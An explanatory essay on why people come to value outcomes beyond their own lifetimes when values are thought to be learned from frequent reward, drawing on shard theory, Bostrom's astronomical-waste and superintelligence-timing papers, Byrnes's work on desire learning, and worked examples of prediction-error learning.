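# Why some people pursue goals that pay off only after their death, if human values are learned from frequent reward

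## The puzzle and where it came from

People sometimes work for outcomes that can come only after their death. A man of seventy plants oaks, leaves money to a university, or spends his last working years trying to lower the chance that humanity dies out in some later century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a well-known example. He has argued that delay in settling space means an immense number of possible good lives are never lived. He calls this loss astronomical waste, and people often use the term for the loss through extinction too. Longtermism is the broader view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Philosophers dispute whether that view is true. Why anyone comes to care about outcomes they won't live to see is a separate, causal question, which belongs to psychology and learning theory as much as to ethics.

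The question took its present shape in an argument about AI. In August 2022 Quintin Pope posted an essay on the forum LessWrong, arguing that human evolution is a poor guide to the goals an AI will end up with. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, introduced Pope in a 2023 episode as a leading researcher in shard theory, an approach that looks for what AI training has in common with the learning a person does within one lifetime. In the essay, Pope was responding to a line of reasoning that another critic has laid out step by step in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*. According to this reasoning, evolution's goal, in so far as it has one, is animals that copy their genes as much as possible, but humans do not want to do that. Since developers make AI systems in something like the way evolution made humans, the argument goes, AI systems will not share their developers' goals either.

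Pope answered that evolution never shaped people's goals directly. It shaped how people learn, and each person then developed goals by learning in a particular childhood and society. He thought the billions of people who have each learned a set of values were much better evidence than the single evolution of the human species. But because this argument rests on how individuals acquire their values, people with unusual values matter to it.

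Commenters on the essay discussed why people do not simply want what evolution selected for. One listed what human learning seems to aim at instead: cooperation, sex, staying alive, and sugary and fatty food, all of which helped our ancestors leave descendants. Another asked why evolution had produced such imperfect stand-ins, and suspected that the real target was too hard. The first commenter agreed, saying that it is very difficult to get any agent to pursue a goal whose results come rarely and mostly after its death. Human values, the commenter wrote, come "pre-densified", meaning that they concern things like food, sex, love and revenge, about which a person gets feedback again and again while alive.

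A second commenter then brought up Bostrom, who seems to value avoiding astronomical waste. Nobody gets repeated feedback on that, so the commenter asked how Bostrom could have come to value it if values come only from such feedback. The commenter guessed that some people value philosophy and following its correct conclusions, but was unsure what valuing philosophy means.

In reply, the commenter attributed these goals to culture. People had to pass on and alter ideas for thousands of years before they had the concept of a long future that a short life might affect. Biological evolution has no such mechanism. The commenter added that developers could give an AI long-range goals by training it to imitate the human thinking that leads to them. The cultural explanation is plausible, but it only explains how people came to have the concept, not why they care about it. Many people understand that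 the future may be long and aren't moved by the idea, so something else has to explain why others are.

### Evolution's stand-ins for fitness

Reward here means a signal inside a learner that strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came just before it. A value is something a person cares about and acts for. Reward may help form a value, but the person may end up valuing something other than what triggered the reward. Feedback is dense when reward comes often and soon after the behaviour it strengthens, as it does with eating. A goal is sparse when achieving it gives feedback rarely or never, and beyond-lifetime when the person would be dead by the time it was achieved. Some sparse goals are not beyond-lifetime. For example, a politician who hopes to win one great election at the end of a long career may well live to win it.

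Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes through one's own offspring and those of relatives. Relatives count because they carry copies of the same genetic variants; a full sister has an even chance of sharing any given one. As a goal, fitness is about as sparsely rewarded and as far beyond a lifetime as a goal can be. Whether a woman's genes spread depends on her own and her sisters' great-grandchildren, and she dies before the result is known, so she can't learn from it or try again.

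Evolution produced desires such as a taste for fat instead of a desire for fitness. A child who eats fatty food now is more likely to survive the winter, and so more likely to have children one day. No animal brain of the distant past could have worked that out, but according to *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay that writers on LessWrong often link to, none had to. Selection favoured brains that generate reward when the animal eats fat, and each animal learned for itself which prey was tastiest. The reward follows the bite closely enough for the animal to connect the two. The bite's effect on the animal's descendants takes years, and the animal never needs to represent it.

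The stand-in can then be rewarding even when it doesn't lead to the thing it stands for. People eat chocolate when the extra calories harm them, and they enjoy sex with contraception, because the brain delivers the reward whether or not descendants are likely to result.

According to the essay, evolution could in principle have made people want fitness itself. A creature that wanted only to spread its genes, and knew that starving would prevent it, would eat without needing to enjoy food. But it would need to know a great deal. People have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and biologists came to understand some of the main causes of reproductive success, such as the trading of favours, even later. Learning from reward also existed for millions of years before any brain could reason about distant consequences. When brains developed that ability, they used it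 to get the rewards that were already there, which was a far smaller change than rebuilding the creature around one abstract aim.

This argument is based on how selection works, with no experiment to support it, and the history of any particular taste is debatable. The puzzle about Bostrom depends only on the more modest claim that evolution left people with rewards for things close at hand.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

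Put generally, the second commenter had found a conflict between three claims.

1. Human values come only from dense feedback within a lifetime.
2. Such feedback can produce only values for things that themselves give such feedback.
3. Some people value things that never give them feedback.

If the first two claims are true, then people value only things that give them feedback, and the third is false. Any two of the claims are consistent with each other, but anyone explaining Bostrom's concern has to reject at least one of the three.

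Claim 1 has a strong reading, on which every human value comes from dense feedback, and a weak reading, on which most do. The first commenter may have meant just the weak one, since the word "only" does not appear in the comment about food and love and was introduced in the question about Bostrom. The weak reading removes the contradiction, because Bostrom's concern can be one of the exceptions. But it doesn't explain what causes the exceptions, and it becomes harder to defend the more of them there are.

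A defender can too easily make the strong reading true by definition. If they answer each awkward case by assuming that the thought must have brought a little satisfaction, no case could count against the claim. Another participant in the thread made a similar complaint, that if human values are just whatever humans have learned, observing that humans learned them tells us nothing. The strong reading has content only if we can identify the reward without first looking at the value it is supposed to explain.

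Claim 2 rules out valuing things that have never given a person any feedback. It is easily confused with the cruder idea that people want nothing but reward, which is hard to believe because most people would refuse to press a button that flooded their brains with reward and killed everybody else. Claim 2 is compatible with that refusal, since other people are a constant source of feedback and so can be valued. How much claim 2 excludes depends on how finely one describes the thing valued. Someone who grew up with dogs and loved them probably does not want a future without dogs, even one she will not live to see. She is a counterexample to claim 2 if she values the dogs of the year 3000 in particular, which have given her no feedback, but not if she simply values dogs, which have given her plenty. Much of the disagreement about how far learned values can reach is about cases like hers.

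Claim 3 concerns only feedback from the outcome itself. In Bostrom's case, that outcome is whether people get to live in other galaxies, something he will never learn. Academics who write about the far future do get other feedback all the time, such as praise from colleagues and the pleasure of finding a neat argument.

### What each explanation gives up

The most deflating explanation is that nobody really values the far future, so claim 3 is false. On this view, a person who campaigns against extinction wants something nearer, such as standing among his peers or the sense of doing important work. He values the far future at most instrumentally, as a means to something else. What he values terminally, for its own sake, rewards him every week. Wei Dai, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, has called morality "in large part a status game" and added that people have reason to keep quiet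 about this, because admitting that one holds a value to gain status lowers one's status. That would explain why the motive stays hidden, but it also makes the view hard to check, since people without the motive would be equally silent about it.

Claim 3 is also hard to reject because it requires only that *some* people have values of this kind, and a single genuine case makes it true. A sceptic who attributes one famous philosopher's goal to vanity still has to find a more immediate motive behind the anonymous bequest and the old man's oaks.

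Status can also shape what someone values. Suppose that friends and teachers approve whenever a young woman shows concern for future generations, and that their approval acts as a reward. It may strengthen her concern so much that she would keep it even with nobody to impress. In that case she really does value the far future, and Claim 2 is the false one, because frequent approval has taught her to value something other than approval, the lives of people not yet born. This case differs in practice from the hidden-motive story in what she would do if the approval stopped.

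Generalisation, which means applying what one learned in familiar cases to new ones, also conflicts with claim 2. In *ricraz's shortform*, Richard Ngo describes how this might happen. In shard theory, a shard is a tendency learned from reward, and some shards are moral, such as caring about other people's welfare. Ngo thinks that simple tendencies like these can combine into something much more like an agent with its own plans, in this case a utilitarian one that aims for the greatest total welfare. A person in whom this happened would have no obvious reason to disregard welfare after her own death.

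*Thou Art Godshatter* contains a small example of the puzzle. Near the end, it asks what people should do with the billion galaxies in the night sky, and rejects filling them with efficient replicators because that prospect doesn't satisfy human tastes for novelty, complexity and challenge. If the essay's account is right, those tastes go back to rewards for things within reach, yet the essay uses them to judge what should happen in other galaxies. However, holding an opinion about galaxies requires no sacrifice and is very different from devoting a life's work to a distant goal.

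Two further explanations conflict with claim 1 in its strong form. One is that reason can move people without reward, as when somebody finds an argument sound and comes to care about what it shows. The second commenter's guess about valuing philosophy looks like an explanation of this type, but it may also be compatible with claim 1. *Thou Art Godshatter* lists discovering important truths and arguing persuasively among the activities that evolution made rewarding. If that is right, a love of philosophy may come from dense feedback, just as a love of fat does, and only the goals it leads people to would lie beyond all feedback. Claim 1 would then survive, but claim 2 would be in doubt.

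The other is inherited concern. Selection may have built in some care for descendants, or for the survival of the group, that nobody has to learn. People who stress learning within a lifetime can reply that genes mostly influence values by changing what a person finds rewarding or the surroundings she ends up in. If a gene merely makes the sight of happy children more rewarding, the value still comes from feedback and claim 1 stands. A finding that concern for the future runs in families would therefore not refute claim 1 unless one also showed that the inheritance bypasses reward.

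The remaining explanation is culture, which is where the 2022 thread ended. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (the "sharp left turn" is a feared sudden leap in what AI systems can do), Pope (2023) explains that in an animal species without culture, each generation goes through many billions of steps of learning and then dies. Everything it learned is lost, except for a slight shift in which inherited traits are common. Humans can pass on what they learn, so a person can receive an idea that would take more than one lifetime to develop.

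This overturns either claim 1 or claim 2, depending on how people acquire and keep the values they are taught. A child may pick up a value as she picks up an accent, by copying, with no reward needed to make it last. Then some values do not come from feedback, and claim 1 is false. Or the copied value may last only where praise, or the fear of disapproval, keeps strengthening it. Then claim 1 still holds, claim 2 is false, and the cultural explanation is the one about approval, spread over many generations. The commenter who pointed to those thousands of years did not choose between these two possibilities.

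## What Bostrom's writings show about his motives

The commenter who brought up Bostrom wrote only that Bostrom seems to value avoiding astronomical waste. "Astronomical Waste", the paper in which Bostrom named the idea, contains a good deal of arithmetic but very little about Bostrom himself.

### How many lives a second of delay costs

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by observing that stars are burning with nobody to use their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives.

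To estimate how many lives a delay prevents, he takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Using a figure from the technical literature, he says machines powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and he assumes that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ in the whole supercluster. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay prevents 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second.

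He also gives a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. He doesn't claim much precision for any of these numbers, and says all that matters is that they are huge.

Lost lives are a loss of value only on three assumptions. The lives must be worth living, which Bostrom thinks is safe to assume for a civilisation able to travel between galaxies. Value must add up across people, so that one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many others are happy too. And a life must not count for less because it comes later. He argues that the last two assumptions can be relaxed a little, because the numbers are so large that a theory which only partly adds up lives, or discounts the future somewhat,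 may still lead to the same conclusion. The value doesn't have to be pleasure, since someone who cares about friendship, noble character or art has just as much to lose.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom puts reducing existential risk ahead of settling space sooner. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently. If settling space one second earlier adds 10²⁹ lives, few charities could do as much good as faster technological progress. But he says that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because humanity might otherwise never settle space at all.

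The paper doesn't show the working for that figure, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the resources of space will last *T* years, and the chance that humanity ever settles it is *p*. If settlement produces value at a steady rate, its expected value is *p* × *T*. Now suppose that people wait *D* years and thereby raise the chance by one percentage point. The expected value becomes (*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *D*), and the two are equal when

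*D* = 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01).

Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if *T* is only one billion years and *p* is already 99%, *D* is 10 million years, and a lower *p* makes it longer. By the same arithmetic, arriving ten years sooner is worth about as much as cutting the risk by one part in a hundred million. Any effect on whether people settle space therefore far outweighs any realistic effect on when, and Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

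All of this depends on the belief that it is bad if a good life never begins, which many people don't share. On a person-affecting view, our duties are mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway, and extinction is bad only because of what it does to them. Bostrom makes a separate argument for people who hold this view. If nobody now alive will ever benefit from the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of roughly six billion people. He calls that a large disaster, but one on a similar scale to world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't outrank everything else.

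He then adds that some people alive now might live to see it. Researchers might learn to stop ageing, and technology forecasts have such a bad record that he thinks nobody should put the chance below about 1%. Those who survive could have billions of years of experience in excellent conditions, so even a small chance would be worth a great deal. Someone who thinks this way should want speed as well as safety, since they have to be alive when the technology arrives. A utilitarian who counts all possible people should always choose safety when the two conflict.

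This part of the paper makes it harder to use as evidence of Bostrom's motives. He gives two reasons to prevent extinction, and one is the hope of living to enjoy what comes afterwards. He was about thirty when he published the paper, and he could have accepted the whole argument about future lives while being moved mostly by the hope of enjoying that future himself.

### A conclusion for utilitarians

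Bostrom also never says in the paper that he is a utilitarian. He addresses its lesson to "standard utilitarians", and a philosopher can work out what a theory requires without holding it. In an interview published as *Mankind is underestimating risk* (2012), he argued that a person's place in time might matter no more than their place in space, since nobody becomes worth less by moving to the moon. But he introduced the consequences conditionally, with the words "If you have that moral point of view".

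Bostrom is less guarded in the opening of the 2003 paper, where he writes of suns lighting empty rooms and of "our great common endowment" running down. This sounds like regret, and it may be, but he may also have wanted a more engaging opening than a count of stars.

More than two decades later, Bostrom published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which appears to give the opposite advice. He asks when humanity should launch AI that far exceeds human intelligence, and judges the answer by the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal.

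In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability *x*, or keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching it makes people's expected lives longer if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to one third if success added only 20 years.

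In his later models, the best delay while researchers make the technology safer is usually a few years at most, though it is longer when the danger starts out very high. Delaying a century to gain one percentage point of safety would be well worthwhile by his 2003 reasoning but disastrous by his 2026 reasoning, because nearly everyone whose interests count in the 2026 paper would be dead by then.

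*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives advice to people who care about the living that was already in Bostrom's 2003 paper, and mainly works it out in detail. The new paper therefore doesn't show that he had stopped caring about the far future. In a preface to the version he posted online, Bostrom explained that he had planned to cover existential risk from the impersonal side as well, which counts everyone who might ever live, but left it out because the text was already so long. The mathematician Olle Häggström, though, comes close to treating the paper as a change of sides. In *Full speed ahead*, he describes it as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent.

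Bostrom said more when readers objected in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One comment there describes *Astronomical Waste* and two other papers as focusing "mostly on what follows from a mundane impersonal perspective", where "mundane" means leaving out exotic possibilities such as our living in a simulation. Bostrom must have written this comment, since it refers to the papers as the writer's own. It also defends working out what follows from different moral positions as a normal thing for philosophers to do. In another reply, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral view a person finds plausible has some of the votes.

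The 2003 paper doesn't show that Bostrom longs to fill the galaxies with people, just as the 2026 paper doesn't show that he would gamble humanity's future for a longer life. But together they make it unlikely that his first four priorities are all to reduce existential risk. If they were, he probably wouldn't have published a case for accepting a lot of it, especially one that people would quote, as a commenter predicted, in favour of going faster. He might well have done so if he gives weight to several moral views and to his own interest in an argument.

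### What he says about his own life

Bostrom has talked about himself at greatest length on Swedish radio, in a programme that Karbing (2022) translated into English as *Nick Bostrom Sommar i P1 Radio Show*. He says that he hated school and that, at about fifteen, he took home a library book of nineteenth-century German philosophers. He read it under an apple tree in his grandparents' garden and felt that he had slept through his life until then. He thought about the size of the universe and about his own brain, which would be dead in a few decades. From then on he felt that time was slipping away and that he had one chance to do something that counted.

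Bostrom says he painted for a while, held two exhibitions in a wood in the rain, and sold a few pictures. He then gave it up for things he thought more important, reasoning that the world's greatest need is unlikely to be more oil paintings. He also remembers six or seven years of deep loneliness, along with a strong sympathy for everything people and animals have to endure. Near the end, he thanks the hundreds of generations whose work and sacrifice built modern civilisation, and says that perhaps we need to carry the baton only a little further.

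These are the closest he comes to stating a motive in the programme. They include compassion, a debt to the dead and a fear of wasting his life, but he doesn't mention his figure of ten trillion people per second. He may have left it out because this was a summer programme for a general audience, most of whom wouldn't have followed a talk full of exponents. Still, the omission suggests that whatever motivated him was in place well before he published the calculation in his early thirties.

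Memory is an imperfect source for any of this. In the radio talk, Bostrom is about fifteen and sitting under an apple tree. In Aeon's *Will humans be around in a billion years or a trillion*, he is sixteen and goes into the library to escape the heat. In Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he is seventeen and takes the book to a forest clearing. Journalists may have introduced some of these differences, and none of them matters much. But if his age and the setting can change between tellings, so can his reasons, which nobody else could observe.

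### The case for a nearer motive

If Bostrom is really motivated by something more immediate than the far future, the obvious candidates are curiosity, status, companionship and fear of his own death.

Curiosity is the motive with the most support. On the radio, Bostrom recalls sitting in the forest for up to half an hour at a time with his mind on one scene or idea, and feeling very happy. In the more recent *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he tells Raskin about a "curiosity mode" between projects, in which he follows scent trails to see where they lead. He also told both audiences how much he had liked stand-up comedy, where you know at once whether a joke has worked. A philosopher, he said on the radio, may go a whole lifetime without finding out whether he is any good. So his work gave him very little feedback on whether he was right, but the pleasure of doing it came all the time. Somebody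 who thinks values are learned from frequent reward would naturally look to that pleasure to explain his motives.

But curiosity better explains why Bostrom became a thinker than what he chose to think about. The foundations of probability, which he studied for his doctorate, could have occupied him for life. He also dropped painting, which he presumably enjoyed too, because he judged it less important. A sceptic can reply that he simply enjoyed philosophy more and found a flattering reason afterwards, and nothing in the radio talk rules that out.

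By the time of the broadcast, Bostrom had written a bestseller and ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had nearly a hundred staff. But he says he had been thinking for many years about how AI and medicine might transform humanity before he went online in 1996 and found others who cared. If that is accurate, admiration can't have started his interest. It could have sustained that interest, and could have turned a fascination with future technology into a concern for future people. The company of like-minded people may have done the same. He says he had felt like an alien who had crashed on this planet, and that at the institute it seemed some other aliens had survived the crash.

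Fear of death is harder to dismiss as a motive. Bostrom told Raskin that he eats only a dish he invented, mainly for health and longevity, and that most people would find its taste disgusting. Both papers discuss how people now alive might escape ageing. One reader of the 2026 paper suggested half seriously that a coalition had seized power in Bostrom's moral parliament, and guessed that its members were egoism, altruism towards the living and "intellectual pursuit for its own sake".

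Someone who wanted only to save their own life would also oppose extinction, so Bostrom's general concern about risk doesn't show which motive he has. People with the two motives would disagree about long delays. Suppose that waiting 200 years would make the arrival of superintelligence one percentage point safer, and that nobody now alive would last that long. Someone who cares about all future lives should agree to wait, while someone who hopes to live for a thousand years should refuse. A person who campaigned for such a delay, and believed it would work, would be giving up their own chance of a longer life. That would be much better evidence of concern for future lives than a paper about what utilitarians should do.

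The same problem affects other people who work on the dangers of AI. Häggström writes that he is 58 and that the head of one AI company has a great deal of influence over whether he reaches 65. Someone who expects a catastrophe within seven years has enough reason to try to prevent it even if they never think about the year 3000. Working to prevent extinction was better evidence that someone had a goal beyond their own lifetime when hardly anyone expected extinction soon.

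### What words and sacrifices can show

If the deflationary answer is right, effort should follow reward. A person whose real motive was standing should drift towards another subject when admiration moves there, and should lose interest in useful work that nobody will hear about. Bostrom's career is a poor test of this. He kept writing on the same questions after Oxford closed his institute, but by then the public was paying far more attention to AI than when he began. He told Raskin that it would have been better if his worries had turned out to be false, and called the way things have gone "an unfortunate vindication". A man who mainly wanted to be right ought to be pleased, but he could easily say he wasn't, and saying so makes a better impression.

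People's statements about their motives have two weaknesses. People may shade the truth to look good, as Bostrom points out in a footnote to the 2026 paper, which also lists glory, profit and influence among the private reasons some people might have for wanting AI sooner. They may also be sincere but wrong, because a person can know what they care about without knowing how they came to care about it. Statements that admit to something unflattering are a little more convincing. In the LessWrong discussion, one of Bostrom's critics insists that living people, the critic included, care about future people, but guesses that they care less about them than about people alive today. That admission is not an obvious way to win approval on a forum where many readers admire impartial concern for everyone.

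Bostrom gives his radio listeners two examples of sacrifice, which is harder to fake than a stated motive. One man who came to help at the institute had given away all his money and one of his kidneys. Another, a student, lived in a tent on campus so that he could give more to charity, and later made a career in the American defence establishment, hoping to make it more humane. Bostrom names neither of them and doesn't quote their reasons, saying only that the first was dedicated to doing as much good in the world as possible.

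Stories like these make it very hard to believe that the two men were just talking. There are easier ways to impress people than giving up a kidney or sleeping in a tent. But these sacrifices show how strongly the men wanted something without showing what it was. The kidney would have gone to somebody alive, and Bostrom doesn't say that the student's donations had anything to do with the far future. Both sacrifices also became known and earned the men praise from a famous philosopher on national radio, though they can hardly have planned on that.

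Bostrom's career is even weaker evidence, because it isn't clear that he gave anything up for it. He calls it a great privilege to go to work each day, and his working life would look much the same if he worked only for enjoyment. His concern may still be sincere, since people often enjoy doing what they think is right.

A clearer case would be someone who made a real sacrifice, with no audience, for a benefit that only people not yet born could receive. An old man who planted oaks on land he was about to sell and told nobody would come close, although he might have done it because he enjoys planting trees.

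## Theories of reward learning: how a value can reach past anything rewarded

The people who will one day sit under an old man's oaks have never rewarded him. If he cares about them, and if values come from reward, he must have learned to care from other rewards. Theories of learning describe several ways this could happen, and the simplest can be explained with a little arithmetic.

### Learning from prediction errors

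In prediction-error learning, a learner predicts how much reward a situation will bring, compares the prediction with the reward that arrives, and adjusts. Suppose it describes every situation by a short list of features, with *x* = 1 for a feature that applies and *x* = 0 for one that doesn't. Each feature has a weight *w*, and the prediction *V* is the sum of the weights of the features that apply. When the reward *r* arrives, the learner changes each weight like this:

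new *w* = old *w* + α × (*r* − *V*) × *x*

The difference *r* − *V* is the prediction error, and the learning rate α sets how big a step the learner takes. Only features that applied at the time get credit or blame, because *x* is zero for the rest. The rule is therefore a crude form of credit assignment, in which a learner determines which of its earlier thoughts or actions a reward should strengthen.

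Suppose a girl notices two features, "someone is helped" and "the person is present". She gets a reward of 1 when she helps somebody in the room, perhaps from seeing them smile, and 0 when somebody is in the room and she doesn't help. Both weights start at zero, and α is 0.5.

The first time she helps, she predicts 0 and gets 1, so the weights on help and presence both rise to 0.5. Next she is with somebody but doesn't help. She predicts 0.5 and gets 0, so the weight on presence falls to 0.25, while the weight on help stays at 0.5. Then she helps again, predicts 0.75 and gets 1, and the weights rise to 0.625 for help and 0.375 for presence. If she continues like this, the weight on help approaches 1 and the weight on presence approaches 0, because only those weights give the correct prediction in both situations.

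Now she thinks about helping somebody on another continent, or somebody who will be born in 300 years. Helping adds 1 to her prediction and presence adds 0, because the person isn't there, so she predicts 1 + 0 = 1. She values helping that person as much as helping someone in the room, although it has never brought her any reward. Claim 1 of the puzzle is therefore true of her, since her values come from dense feedback, all of it from people close by, but claim 2 is false, since she also values something that has never rewarded her.

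The result depends on her having spent time with people without helping them. If the two features had always occurred together, every reward would have changed both weights by the same amount, so the final weights would have depended on where they started. If both started at zero, they would have stopped changing at 0.5 each, when they added up to 1, and she would value helping a future person half as much as helping a present one. If they started at 0 for help and 1 for presence, they would already have fitted her experience and never changed, and she would place no value on helping future people.

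Someone who expects a reward of 1 from helping a neighbour but gets 0.3 can correct her prediction the same afternoon. She can't correct a prediction about helping somebody born in 300 years, because she won't be alive to see the outcome. Since the outcome never produces a prediction error for her, the value she places on helping that person stays the same, whether or not it is sensible.

However, she has to do the work for that person now, and any unpleasantness comes now too. Suppose she gives up her Saturdays to it and each one brings a reward of −0.2, when she had predicted 1. Suppose she also notices a third feature, "this is a Saturday spent on people I'll never meet". If she learns from these Saturdays as she learns from everything else, the weight of that feature will eventually settle at −1.2, since 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. She will still value helping people, but she will have learned to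 make an exception for people in the future.

So this rule explains how someone could come to value the far future, and also why they would stop valuing it if they acted on that value for long. A theory has to add something to this rule to explain people who keep pursuing such goals for decades.

### Shard theory

Shard theory gives a more detailed account of what gets the credit for a reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the AI research centre CHAI, describes the version that Pope developed with Alex Turner. In its example, a friend's smile activates a person's reward system. Credit assignment then strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a shard, a lasting influence on their decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends.

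Although the smiles formed the shard, it need not be a desire for smiles or reward, because the thoughts that gained strength were about the friend. A man with this shard may look after his friend's interests when the friend is away and can't smile at him, and he may refuse a drug that would feel better than friendship.

On AXRP, Pope described values partly as preferences among plans. People use their values to compare plans or outcomes, and their values also affect which plans come to mind. Someone wondering how to get his mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. A plan can concern any time or place a person can think about, so someone can use preferences learned at the family dinner table to compare two versions of the year 3000.

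Pope had earlier suggested a more unusual reason why people care what the future contains. Answering a 2022 LessWrong question, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, he argued that the brain's circuits come to have aims of their own, which differ from the reward that shaped them. His reasoning was that the brain slowly prunes circuits it doesn't use, so a circuit that happens to steer a person towards situations that activate it should last longer than one that doesn't. After some years, most of the surviving circuits should have this effect. He thinks this is why people flinch at the idea of a future without trees, cats or clouds, which they have built up circuits for dealing with. The flinch should be stronger the more complex a thing is and the more often people deal with it, and they should feel it a little even at the idea of a future without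 pain or war.

This comes close to a theory of beyond-lifetime goals, but pruning alone can't fully explain such goals. Whether cats exist in the year 3000 doesn't affect which circuits a living person uses, so pruning can only favour an influence on what happens during that person's life. If the flinch extends to later centuries, it does so by generalisation, as the girl's concern for people does. The idea also fits an attachment to familiar things much better than it fits Bostrom's calculation, which is about people in distant galaxies whom nobody has dealt with. Pope tentatively suggested that learning from reward produces "expansive" values, such as wanting many happy people in the future, while learning to model the world produces values that aim to preserve things. Another participant found the idea of self-preserving circuits too strong, and thought that curiosity and boredom would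 explain a liking for variety more simply.

Pope's comments on moral philosophy in the same answer are more helpful. Imagine somebody who learned early in life not to steal and now encounters utilitarianism, which can allow him to rob a bank if the money makes enough people happy. He may reject utilitarianism, adopt a version that keeps the rule against stealing, or use it only where his earlier values give little guidance, such as in choosing between charities. Hardly anyone learns rules in childhood about what should happen in other galaxies, so a new theory about them conflicts with few existing values. If Pope is right, we should expect some people to reason like utilitarians about the next billion years but behave conventionally towards their families.

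According to an overview, *Shard Theory*, the programme aims to explain how a learner's reinforcement schedule, meaning which rewards it gets and when, systematically relates to the values it learns. If the programme succeeded, we could say which childhood rewards, in which order, produce an adult who worries about the year 3000. Nobody has come close to working that out for humans. By the end of 2022, the theory still lacked a precise definition of a shard.

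### Desires that outrun their training

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, takes the problem of fading values more seriously. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes two kinds of learning that continue throughout life. One changes beliefs, as when somebody tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, and leaves your desires as they were. The other changes desires according to reward. When you enjoy an activity, you want to do it again, and when depression takes away the enjoyment, the desire goes too.

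The second kind of learning keeps bringing desires closer to what is actually rewarding. In a comment under the essay, Byrnes describes a mouse that learns to like the smell of cheese because eating follows it. If the smell stops leading to cheese, the mouse generally soon stops liking it. By this reasoning, the girl should soon stop giving up her Saturdays.

But some desires don't seem to fade like this, and Byrnes illustrates them with a thought experiment. A supernatural being offers him a button that would vaporise a planet of billions of peaceful aliens, so far away that nothing there could ever affect him. If he pressed it, his spouse would get a small bubble tea and nobody would ever know. He would refuse, but an agent rewarded only for visible results would have no reason to. Byrnes argues that thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself, as real and immediate as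 stubbing a toe. Human reward depends partly on what a person is thinking, so pressing the button would lower his reward even though he would never see the results.

Why hasn't he learned to stop minding? Byrnes suggests that the brainstem has innate detectors for things like human faces, voices and touch. While these are responding, another part of the brain learns to recognise people, and it comes to respond even to the idea of a person suffering. When nobody is around, it keeps responding but stops learning. In terms of the rule above, the learning rate α is zero whenever no person is present. However large the prediction errors from the girl's bad Saturdays are, they are multiplied by zero, so the weight on help stays at 1. Byrnes says this account is oversimplified, and it is a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

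He thinks fears can survive in a similar way. If the idea of a spider sets off a strong bodily reaction, a harmless garden spider sets it off too. Nothing in the brain marks the reaction as a mistake, so the fear may survive encounters with thousands of harmless spiders. A dread of human extinction might persist in the same way, since thinking about extinction brings on the dread and no experience ever shows that it was misplaced.

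People also deliberately protect their goals from change. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. He imagines a man who is years into a disarmament project and making progress, and is offered a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. The man declines because he wants disarmament and would stop working for it if he attended. Someone devoted to the far future has the same reason to avoid anything that might make her content to forget about it. Byrnes considers this a strong tendency with exceptions, since people are often glad of how their desires change with age.

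Byrnes's account works best for future people who would suffer. A person who hates the idea of billions dying in some later century is responding to victims, as he does to the aliens. But most of what Bostrom calls astronomical waste consists of lives that never begin, and people who never exist don't suffer. To feel for them as Byrnes describes, you would first have to picture them as people who are missing something. Some readers of Bostrom may do that, but compassion for the people around us doesn't obviously lead to this further step.

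### Means that become ends

John David Pressman, who writes about AI and has built AI agents, thinks most human values begin as means to something else. In his view, a small set of innate rewards, for things like warmth and food, works with general drives such as boredom to train a much larger set of wants, each of which originally led to something innately rewarding. He suspects that even the wish to have children, as distinct from the desire for sex or love for a baby once it arrives, is largely one of these learned wants. For most of history children brought a family labour and protection, but now they are an expense, and birth rates have been falling for two centuries.

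People dispute the causes of falling birth rates, but if Pressman is right about them, a want that begins as a means can disappear when it stops being useful, and concern for the year 3000 should be especially fragile. A participant in the 2022 discussion gave examples of wants that can outlast their original purpose. Religious tolerance began in many Western countries as a way to end bitter conflict, and people later came to value it in itself. People who become tough in harsh surroundings may still value toughness when life gets easier.

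A small change to the learning rule shows how a means can come to feel like an end. In temporal-difference learning, which Byrnes thinks the brain uses in some form, the learner compares its prediction with *r* + γ*V*′ instead of *r* alone, where *V*′ is its prediction for the next situation and γ is a discount factor just below 1. A situation that brings no reward itself then gains value from what it leads to. Suppose a philosopher gets a reward of 1 from solving a problem. Having a promising problem becomes worth γ to her, and reading about a subject that regularly supplies such problems becomes worth γ². If that subject is the future of humanity, she may come to enjoy thinking about it without considering what she gets out of it.

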